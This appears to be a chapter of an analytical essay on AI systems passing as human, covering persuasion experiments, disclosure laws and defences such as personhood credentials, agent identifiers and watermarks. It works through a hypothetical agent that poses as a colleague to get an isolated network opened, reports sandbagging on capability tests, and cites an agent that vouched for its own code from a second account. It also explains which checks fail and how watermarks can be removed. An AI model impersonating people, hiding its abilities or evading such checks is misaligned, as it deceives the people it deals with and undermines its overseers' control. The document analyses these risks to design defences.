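Impersonation matters mainly in cases like the janitor's, where a system can gain a lot by claiming to be human because its messages reach someone who doesn't know where they come from. It gains nothing by this claim if the only person it can reach is sitting at its terminal. Babcock and colleagues point out that the action that releases a system may look harmless, especially to a non-expert who doesn't see why plugging something in should matter. Many current AI agents have email accounts and web browsers, so they can contact strangers without escaping.

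### Four things a system could gain

Most obviously, an AI that passes as human can get help from people who would refuse a machine or report it. Studies of business calls give some idea of how often people refuse. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) tested a voice chatbot that offered loads to 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Response rates were about 11% lower when the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine. Filler words and interjections raised response rates, even with disclosure. *Frontiers*, a 2019 article on sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, reports a far larger effect. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient human workers, and disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

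The difference between these results is unsurprising, since a driver wants a load whoever offers it, while someone who gets an unwanted sales call may be looking for a reason to hang up. Neither experiment involved a dangerous request, and people may have become more used to talking machines since 2019. But both support premise 4, because in each, people cooperated more with the same system when they didn't know it was a machine.

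An AI system can also impersonate a colleague or supervisor to gain that person's authority. If it proposes an unusual step as a machine, it has to give reasons, but an employee may carry out a manager's request without hearing any. A false identity can also make a system's support for its own work look independent. When the Mythos 5 agent vouched for its own code from a second account, it was trying to supply the outside opinion that a careful maintainer would want.

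Some accounts and services, such as survey panels, are only for people, and an AI that is known to be one can't get into them however persuasive it is. Westwood calculated that a few dozen AI agents could change who was ahead in a national poll, but this would work only if the polling company took them for human respondents.

Impersonation also makes it harder to stop a system and undo its work after something has gone wrong, because people have to know which actions were its own. If the system always used one account with its name on it, they can suspend that account and go through its history, but if it used invented names, they first have to work out which accounts it controlled, and they may overlook one or suspend an innocent person. The company running the system usually has records of what it sent, so this matters most to outsiders such as website operators, and when the company is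 slow to help or doesn't know there is a problem.

### An approval request by message

Suppose a company keeps an AI agent on a test network with no internet access, but lets it use the staff chat to report results. Only Tom, an administrator, can open the network, and he is supposed to do so only if Dana, the project lead, approves. One afternoon, the agent messages Tom in the chat, posing as Priya from the data team. It asks him to open the network until five and says that Dana is fine with it.

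| What Tom might do | Result |
|---|---|
| Look for signs that a machine wrote it | Fails, because two casual sentences contain almost no evidence |
| Follow the rule that requests from AI systems need a security review | Fails, because he thinks the request came from Priya |
| Ask in the same chat whether it is really her | Fails, because the agent answers |
| Call Priya on the number in the staff directory | Holds, because the real Priya says she sent nothing |
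| Wait until Dana approves the change with her security key | Holds, because the agent has no key and no approval appears |

The checks that still work don't require Tom to recognize a machine, and they would also stop a human impostor or a real colleague who had misunderstood Dana. So premise 5 is true of this company to the extent that Tom relies on the first three checks.

Dana's key proves that she approved the change, but not that she understood it. If a message had convinced her that the change was routine, she might approve it, and the key would not stop her. It helps if the approval page takes its description of the change from the network software rather than from whoever made the request. The key also protects nothing if Tom can open the network without it and sometimes does so to save time.

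### Persuasion by a machine that admits what it is

One objection is that people already trust machines too much, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. This objection is stronger now that researchers have tested how well a machine persuades people who know it is one.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. It rose about 1 point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be chance. Nearly all the readers who saw the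 AI label believed it.

Earlier findings were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI. The findings may differ partly because of what researchers measured, since people can think less of a source and still change their minds.

Labels made no difference in live conversation either. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy. Participants' views moved 12.6 points towards the bot's position without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. But 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, including those who saw no label. The experiment therefore shows that a label changes little when people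 already know they are talking to an AI, but it can't show the effect of hiding that fact from them.

A third group in the same experiment saw the label together with the bot's instructions, including the order to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Their views moved only 6.3 points, so telling people the bot's aim protected them better than only reminding them that it was a bot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* similarly reports that people found a model less persuasive when researchers had led them to see it as politically biased.

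A short warning about a system's purpose may not be enough to protect people from its influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalog in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. Of those who used an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored titles higher, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used an AI assistant told to promote them. Adding a warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered the assistant's figure only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the assistant was told to hide its aim, the figure fell to 40.7%, but people rarely noticed which books it had promoted.

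Two experiments came closer to testing disguise itself. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had a model argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. The model was equally persuasive whether the researchers introduced it as an AI or as an "expert", though they never said the expert was human. In comments afterwards, 45% of the expert group clearly referred to a human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell.

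*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a more thorough disguise and got a different result. People who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 debated it with an AI. Some knew it was an AI, while others thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. For the second group, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes and ran the experiment only during office hours. The same model wrote all the replies, in the same human-like tone. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were debating an AI and by about 13 points among those who thought their partner was human.

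The advantage of the disguise may be smaller than measured, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who had doubted that their partner was human. Those who remained may have been more trusting than average, and the researchers did not exclude similarly skeptical people from the AI group. They suggest that health matters more to people personally than the topics Boissin and colleagues covered, and that people have grown warier of AI. Either could explain why the results differ, but so could the weaker disguise in the earlier experiment.

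The objection is therefore right about much persuasion by argument. But it weakens premise 4 less than it seems to, because the participants in these experiments had agreed to read or listen. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of chat, and note that people could ignore a real campaign. The truck drivers and the sales customers could ignore the chatbot or hang up, and disclosure made a difference in those cases. Many safeguards also don't depend on how persuasive a message is. Tom might find the case for opening the network excellent and still refuse if he knew that the agent inside it had made the request.

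### Open hiring, keys and human criminals

A system that needs human help could also just pay for it. The people at Andon Labs who stocked Claudius's shop knew they were working for an AI, and plenty of freelancers would probably do the same. Most of the truck drivers who would have answered a chatbot that didn't disclose it was an AI evidently also answered one that did. If disclosure reduces responses by 11%, about 12% more calls make up for it. About five times as many calls could make up even the loss in the sales experiment, and automated calls cost little.

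Open hiring works for ordinary errands, but asking more people raises the chance that somebody reports the request. If 1 person in 100 would report a suspicious job offer from an AI, a system that approached 100 people would have a 63% chance of being reported at least once, and one report may be enough for its operators to shut it down. Open hiring also fails when a task needs a particular person, because a freelancer can collect a parcel or solve a puzzle but can't give Dana's approval.

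Another objection is that important access depends on documents and keys. A well-run bank doesn't release a large sum because someone writes convincingly. This is largely correct, and it is the best reason to think the damage from impersonation can be kept small. But people issue the keys, replace lost ones and make exceptions for customers in trouble, often after a conversation. Keys also don't protect some valuable things, such as a volunteer's trust in a code review or a forum member's belief that a story really happened. Organizations should work the way the objection describes, and premise 5 is about how far they still fall short.

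A harder objection to answer is that fraud should take priority. Criminals already use AI to pose as people and steal money, while the clearest cases of a system posing as a person unprompted come from tests. Anyone with a limited budget should probably spend most of it on preventing fraud. But fraud doesn't count against the argument, because premise 3 includes systems that pass as human on instruction. Much of the spending would also help against AI agents that act unprompted, since calling the person being impersonated exposes them as well as fraudsters.

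Defenses against fraud would still miss some impersonation by a company's own AI agents. They tend to treat messages from outside as suspicious and messages from inside as safe, but these agents write from inside and may know the staff and their projects well. An AI company can also help stop a fraudster by closing their account, but it may not know that one of its own agents needs stopping.

### Hiding ability from assessors

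Overseers also need to know what a system can do. Developers and governments test AI models for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide which safeguards the models need. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a model that deliberately underperforms could go into use with too few safeguards. A model can feign limitations in this way without impersonating a human, but doing so still weakens oversight.

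Psychologists have the same problem with people who fake memory loss. One method is a test with two possible answers to each question. Someone who remembers nothing and guesses will get about 50 of 100 questions right, and will get 35 or fewer less than once in 500 tests. A person who scores that badly probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this on three small language models. The test had 500 questions in each of four subjects, each with ten possible answers, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. The table shows the models' accuracy in economics under three instructions.

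| Instruction | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 54.6% | 49.2% | 52.2% |
| Deliberately underperform | 54.8% | 30.0% | 51.2% |
| Pick the least likely answer | 2.4% | 24.7% | 3.0% |

When told to underperform, no model scored below chance in any subject, so the psychologists' method would have caught none of them. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction, although they could avoid right answers very well when the prompt told them to choose the least likely one. Llama did get worse, but it chose option E or F 58% of the time, regardless of which answer was right. On physics questions whose right answer was E, it scored about 33 percentage points higher than when it was trying.

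Turing expected unsuitable mistakes to reveal a faulty machine, and Llama made such mistakes. Assessors could notice the pattern if they could compare these mistakes with Llama's normal answers. Larger models may choose more believable mistakes, so this result is weak evidence about them.

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, made the task harder by turning it into a contest. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organizers confirm that the models had the ability. The other three did not hide any ability but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had to identify the models that were hiding ability. It caught one of the two, missed the other, and wrongly flagged the remaining three. Reading the answers helped little, because a model that imitates a weaker one well gives similar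 answers.

The second team did somewhat better once it could train the models further, getting two of five right. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both underperforming models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. But assessors who only need to measure a model's abilities can give every model this training before testing it, as Taylor and colleagues recommend for now. It may not work as well on a model that has its own reasons to underperform, because the researchers had trained the behavior in, and such behavior may be easier to remove.

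Assessors can also check whether a model does worse when the stakes appear different. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test that gives a model harmless questions, then repeats the ones it got right with a notice that they belong to an assessment of dangerous abilities. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that made this claim seem true. Some drop in the score is normal, because a model that gets each question right 90% of the time will miss about a tenth of them on a second attempt even without the notice. A larger drop with the notice than without it suggests that the notice led the model to hold back.

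### Limits that developers impose

In AI safety, "artificial stupidity" refers to proposals to give a system real limits, for example by capping its memory, speed or knowledge near human levels so that people can keep up with it. Babcock and colleagues suggest related measures, such as denying a system access to psychology books and details of the computer it runs on, and preventing it from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. They also point out that a system meant to learn what people value needs information about people, which would also help it manipulate them.

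A system can exceed a pretended limit if it tries, but not an imposed one. A model that has never seen the researchers' names can't list them, however hard anyone presses it, while a model instructed to act as if it didn't know them still can. A persona prompt that describes a forgetful teenager therefore doesn't prevent the model from using what it remembers, even if a developer wrote the prompt for good reasons.

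Developers can mistake underperformance for inability in their own models. Taylor and colleagues warn that a superficial attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge may only teach it to underperform on questions about that knowledge. The model passes the safety test and the developer believes the ability is gone, but a little further training could bring it back. The result is as misleading as deliberate underperformance, even though nobody intended to deceive anyone.

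Real human-like limits would also make a system easier to mistake for a person. Centaur's ability to recall 256 digits would expose it, but a system that could really hold only about seven digits in memory would give a human answer without pretending. Developers who adopted such limits to make a system easier to control would have more reason to make sure it identifies itself as an AI.

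## Disclosure rules and proof of being a person

Tom could expose the impostor in the staff chat by calling the real Priya, without having to work out whether a machine had written the message. Other remedies, such as laws requiring AI systems to identify themselves or digital proof that someone is a person, can also work without detecting machine-written text. How much a remedy helps depends largely on whether the message comes from an honest company, a fraudster, or an AI agent acting against its operator's wishes.

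### The case for a duty to disclose

From 1865, British law required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. In *Turing's Red Flag*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2015) proposed an equivalent for AI. Designers should build an autonomous system so that people are unlikely to mistake it for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of every interaction. A chatbot that introduces itself as an AI next to a photograph of a smiling employee would meet the second requirement but probably not the first.

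Walsh worries that an AI posing as someone we trust could manipulate us. People might also have accidents because they expect human abilities from a system that lacks them. The disclosure rule would also apply between machines. Someone who sends a bot to negotiate the price of a car should be able to find out whether it is dealing with a person or another bot.

When Walsh asked Apple's assistant Siri whether it was a computer, it replied, "I can neither confirm nor deny my current existential status." Few people took Siri for a human in 2015, but Walsh thought the joke set a dangerous precedent.

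In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called AI systems that pass as human "counterfeit people" and "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", and wanted to outlaw them (quoted in Daily Nous, *Dennett on AI*). Schliesser's *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023) calls the essay alarmist. The claim that these systems are the most dangerous artifacts is hard to defend, given that nuclear weapons exist.

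A forged banknote cheats whoever accepts it, and it also makes shopkeepers examine everyone else's notes. When AI impersonates humans, honest people similarly lose some of the trust they used to receive without proof. In Rathi and colleagues' experiment, for example, readers mistook some of the real people for machines.

In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), the computer scientist asked a US Senate subcommittee to support an "absolute right to know" whether one is dealing with a person or a machine. He also suggested better ways of proving identity online, to protect people from impostors who pose as specific individuals. These would also help against human impostors, whom the right to know does not cover, since a message that falsely claims to come from your sister does the same harm whether a person or a machine wrote it.

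One objection to disclosure rules is that some disguises are harmless or even helpful. Walsh concedes that an AI posing as human might make interactive fiction more engaging and, more controversially, that robots might be better companions for the elderly if they seemed human. In the experiment by Ballot and colleagues, an AI weakened belief in a conspiracy theory more when people thought it was human. Disclosure rules can easily accommodate fiction, because someone who starts a game usually knows that software controls the characters. Dementia care is harder, because a patient may be happier believing that a robot seal is alive and may be unable to understand a label saying it isn't.

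A more serious objection is that nobody can enforce such a rule against the people who do the most harm. Anyone can download openly available models, and Russell considers it essentially impossible to police the spread of software. The suggested solution is hardware that runs only approved programs, which Russell admits would be a huge undertaking.

This objection is right about criminals but not about businesses, which have addresses and can pay fines. So it is only a weak reason to abandon disclosure rules, though it does count against relying on them alone.

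### What the law requires in December 2026

The table shows the main rules in the EU and California.

| Rule | Who must act | Duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1), since August 2, 2026 | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people | Ensure people know by the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | Up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower) |
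| California's bot law | Anyone who uses a bot online to deceive people about a sale or a vote | Disclose the bot to avoid liability | None in the section itself |
| California SB 243, since January 1, 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Notify users if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| California AB 1609, signed September 28, 2026 | Businesses with over $500 million in annual revenue | Never present a customer service chatbot as human, and disclose it if a reasonable person is likely to be misled | Up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one |

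The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the Commission's interpretation of Article 50, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under their own name. A retailer that builds its own chatbot is therefore a provider.

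The system must identify itself whenever someone asks what it is. The Commission also expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or AI companions. A note in the terms and conditions is not enough disclosure, nor is the word "assistant" by itself.

The results of *RealityTest* suggest that many chatbots would fail that last requirement without special instructions. A permanent label in the chat window is more reliable because it appears whatever the model writes. But a model that claims to be human could still confuse a customer despite the label, so a company needs both the label and a model that doesn't make that claim.

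AI agents must disclose that they are artificial and who they are acting for. If a provider can't predict whether an agent will deal with people, it must design the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

The duty has several limits:

- **Obvious cases.** Providers don't have to tell people what is already obvious, but the Commission restricts this to cases where an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt. A code-review chatbot for professional developers qualifies. A lifelike robotic pet does not, so the Commission would require disclosure in a case much like that of the robot seal.
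- **Police work.** Systems that the law authorizes for detecting or investigating crimes are exempt, and the Commission's examples include an AI undercover agent. A public hotline for reporting crimes is not exempt.
- **Research.** The Act excludes systems developed and used only for scientific research. The Commission's example is an experiment on whether people can tell AI from humans in speech. Ethics and data protection rules still apply.
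- **Messages that people send.** An employee who properly reviews an AI's draft and sends it doesn't have to mention the AI.

The exception for reviewed messages is probably the easiest to abuse. A company could have one employee approve hundreds of replies an hour. The Commission writes that the mere possibility of human review doesn't remove the duty to disclose, but an outsider can't tell how carefully anyone read a reply.

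A July 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed other deadlines but kept the August date for Article 50, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

California's bot law, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, is narrower. It applies only if someone intends to mislead people about a bot's artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of its messages and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. Accounts like those of the Zurich researchers, which argued with Reddit users about their opinions, would mostly fall outside the law. An attempt to amend it, recorded in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

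The state's later laws don't require proof of intent. Under the companion chatbot law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), it is enough that a reasonable person would be misled. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) explains the right to sue under that law. Another law, described in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), adds protections for children. Public prosecutors can enforce them, and families can sue if a violation harms a child.

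The customer service law, whose text is in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), should take effect on January 1, 2027. It requires disclosure. If a customer asks for a person, it also requires large businesses to make a good-faith effort to provide one within 15 minutes, or to offer an appointment within one business day. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law.

The law doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the deterrent effect of a $10,000 penalty depends on how courts count. If they count each misled customer separately, misleading 1,000 customers could cost a company $10 million. If they count a badly designed chatbot as one violation, the fine would be 0.002% of $500 million, which the company would hardly notice.

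Colorado, Utah and Maine have similar disclosure requirements, according to ZwillGen. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need consent before using them. The ruling doesn't give people a general right to know whether they are talking to a person or an AI.

These laws will mainly change what honest companies do, especially those that had left disclosure to the model. A romance scammer is already risking prison for fraud, so a fine for failing to disclose adds little deterrence. An AI agent can't pay a fine, so any fine would have to fall on its operator. That gives the operator a reason to train and monitor the agent better, but it doesn't stop an agent that has already begun to lie.

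### How a personhood credential works

Disclosure depends on the machine or its operator. A *personhood credential* lets a person prove something instead. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, argue that such tools can protect privacy while showing who is real online. One way to build them works like this:

1. Ana applies to an issuer, such as a government office. The issuer checks that she is a real person and that it hasn't already given her a credential.
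2. Her phone creates a long secret number, and the issuer signs it digitally without seeing it. The issuer knows that Ana has a credential but can't recognize it when she uses it.
3. When Ana joins a forum, her phone calculates a pseudonym from the secret and the forum's name. It also sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that convinces the forum that the pseudonym comes from a properly signed secret without revealing the secret.
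4. The forum checks the proof and whether the pseudonym already has an account. If it doesn't, Ana can join.

The pseudonym is

pseudonym = *f*(secret, name of the service)

where *f* always gives the same output for the same inputs, and nobody can feasibly work back from the output to the secret. Ana therefore has the same pseudonym whenever she returns to the forum, which can limit her to one account and make a ban last. A dating site sees a different pseudonym, and the two sites can't tell from the pseudonyms that they have the same user.

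The credential shows that a person enrolled, but not who is typing now. It mainly limits how many accounts one operator can run. If a polling company required credentials, each agent in Westwood's calculation would need one from a different person. At a hypothetical price of $50 each, credentials for the 52 agents in the largest case would cost $2,600, which is not much for someone who wants to influence an election. Credentials for 100,000 fake accounts would cost $5 million at that price. Credentials are therefore better at stopping large groups of impostors than small ones.

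### Lent, sold and stolen credentials

If Ana sells her credential, the buyer can open accounts on every site she hasn't joined, and Ana can no longer join those sites herself. This discourages people who use the internet a lot from selling, but not people who need money and rarely go online. An issuer can make selling harder by storing the secret in a phone's security chip and requiring a fingerprint for each use. But Ana could still rent the credential out by keeping the phone and approving logins for someone else's bots.

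A stolen credential is harder to deal with, partly because of the privacy protections. Nobody can list the sites where the thief has used it, since its pseudonyms have no visible connection to each other. The issuer can cancel the credential and give Ana a new secret, but this also gives her a new pseudonym everywhere. People banned from a forum could then falsely report a theft and rejoin under a new pseudonym. An issuer can limit how often people get replacements, but this harms people whose credentials really are stolen twice.

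Ana might also let an AI agent use her credential, for example to book appointments. This is reasonable if the site only requires a person to be responsible for the account, but it is misleading on a dating site or in a survey that pays for Ana's own opinions. A site could require a fingerprint before each session, but Ana could provide it and then let the agent write.

An agent acting against its operator's wishes can't get a proof-of-personhood credential by itself if the issuer requires applicants to appear in person. But it might not need its own credential if it works in a browser where its user has already logged in. Sites can reduce this risk by asking for a new proof before important actions, and phones can show the user what the proof is for.

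### Privacy, exclusion and existing systems

The credential only keeps sites from linking accounts through the credential itself. Sites can still compare email addresses, devices and writing styles, so unconnected pseudonyms don't guarantee anonymity. Desai and colleagues found that a language model can sometimes recognize an author from the writing alone.

A single issuer also has a lot of power. A government could refuse credentials to its critics, who would lose access to much of public life if most sites required a credential. Several independent issuers would limit this power but weaken the rule of one credential per person. Ana can open ten accounts on a site that accepts ten issuers unless the issuers compare records, which requires some shared information about who she is.

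Many people also lack documents, a suitable phone, or a way to reach an enrollment office. Body scans can replace documents, but checking for duplicates becomes harder as the system grows. Suppose, as an invented example, that a scanner wrongly matches two different people once in a billion comparisons. If it must compare each new applicant with 100 million people already enrolled, nearly 1 in 10 honest applicants will appear to have enrolled before. Combining several measurements makes such mistakes rarer.

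India's identity system, Aadhaar, shows that checking for duplicates is possible on a very large scale. It has enrolled more than a billion people by scanning each person's ten fingerprints and both irises. But Aadhaar gives each person an identity number, so it is evidence only that the first step of a personhood credential can work, and doesn't show that the later steps can protect privacy.

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, is closer to the full idea. It scans people's irises to give each person one credential, which they can use without giving their name. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data there. Its connection to OpenAI illustrates a fair complaint that people may have to prove they are human partly because of products the same industry sells.

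### Identifiers for AI agents

An AI agent can have its own credential. The operator registers the agent and receives a signed digital document, which the agent attaches to its messages. The recipient's software checks the signature. The European Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold such documents, which would include the agent's identity and permissions.

An identifier of this kind gives people more information than a label reading "AI". If an agent orders 400 chairs instead of 40, the seller knows whom to call. The identifier also protects honest operators, since a fraudster can't easily forge the signature of a bank's agent. If Ana's agent had both an identifier and proof that a credential holder had authorized it, a site could accept it as her agent without mistaking it for Ana.

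But an agent that wants to deceive someone can omit its identifier. The Mythos 5 agent that vouched for its own code, for example, would have had good reason to do so. A software project could refuse contributions from anyone without identification, but then its human volunteers would have to identify themselves too.

### Watermarks

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognize them. One way to do this is with a watermark, a hidden pattern in the output. Systems on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists source code and very short sequences of characters among the exceptions.

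One common way to watermark text uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word, into "green" and "red" words. The division depends on the preceding words, so it keeps changing. The program that picks the model's words favors green ones where several would fit, and a detector with the key counts them. Human text should be about half green. For a passage of *n* words with *g* green ones, the detector calculates

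z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green words exceeds the human average. With 140 green words out of 200, z is about 5.7, which would happen by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 million human passages. A six-word chat message contains far less evidence. All six words will be green in 1 out of 64 human messages, and in only about 12% of watermarked messages if the model picks green words 70% of the time. The San Diego persona mostly wrote messages of about this length, though a detector could combine evidence from many of them.

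Rewording the text with another model replaces many of the green words and weakens the watermark. Someone running an openly available model can also turn the watermark off. In the *Atlantic* essay, Dennett hoped for something like the pattern on banknotes that stops copiers from reproducing them. That pattern works because few companies make copiers, but anyone with a suitable computer can run a language model.

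A watermark also shows only that a model chose the words. The detector may flag an email that an honest employee had an AI draft, but it won't flag one that a human fraudster wrote without help.

### Confirming through a second channel or in person

When Tom calls Priya, he learns whether a particular person made the request, which is usually what he needs to know. He couldn't learn this from a personhood credential, since a human impostor could have one too.

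The call is a useful check only if Tom gets the number from a source the impostor doesn't control. If he rings a number given in the message, an accomplice or a cloned voice may answer. An incoming call that sounds like Priya is also weak evidence, because the voice may be faked, so it is safer for Tom to hang up and dial the number he already has.

An AI agent inside the company may be able to edit the staff directory or redirect calls, which an outside fraudster can't do. The agent should therefore not be able to change the directory. A face-to-face meeting avoids this problem, but it is slow and may be impossible if the colleague works in another country.

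Nobody can confirm every message this way, so a sensible company would require confirmation only for a short list of actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details or opening a protected network. It should also apply the rule to everyone, because an impostor is likely to pose as the manager employees least want to question.

### When the machine does not cooperate

Disclosure notices, agent identifiers and watermarks show that an AI is involved, while personhood credentials and second channels provide evidence about a human. The table compares how well each remedy works with the three actors.

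| Remedy | What it shows | Honest company | Fraudster | Agent acting against its operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure notice | The other party is an AI | Displays it | Leaves it out | May leave it out or deny it |
| Agent identifier | Which AI it is and who answers for it | Attaches it | Leaves it off | Uses an account without one |
| Watermark | A model chose the words | Keeps it on | Rewords the text or turns it off | Needs another model or tool to remove it |
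| Personhood credential | A person enrolled | Doesn't use one for its chatbot | Buys, rents or steals some | Needs access to a person's credential |
| Second channel | A particular person made the request | Confirms it | Has to control both channels | Has to control both channels |

Marking messages from AI systems can make unmarked messages seem safer than they are. In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 messages come from people, 450 from honest companies' AI systems and 50 from fraudsters' AI systems. If only the honest companies mark their messages, 550 messages are unmarked, and 50 of those (9%) come from fraudsters' systems. Someone who assumes that every unmarked message comes from a person will be right about 91% of them but wrong about every message from a fraudster's system.

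Requiring proof from people has the opposite drawback, which is that it excludes some honest people. Suppose a site accepts messages only from credential holders, 50 of the 500 people have no credential, and the fraudsters obtain enough credentials to send 5 messages. The site then blocks 45 of the 50 fraudulent messages but also shuts out 50 honest people. Excluding them may be acceptable for a paid survey but not for a forum where people seek help in an emergency.

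A mark on AI output can still work against a company's own agent if the agent doesn't control the mark. The operator's software adds a watermark as it picks the words, so the agent can't decide to leave it out. Tom's company could also set its chat server to label every message from the agent's account as automated. The agent could still write "Hi, it's Priya", but Tom would see the label beside the message. To avoid the label, the agent would need Priya's password or an outside email account, so the company also has to keep the agent from getting either.
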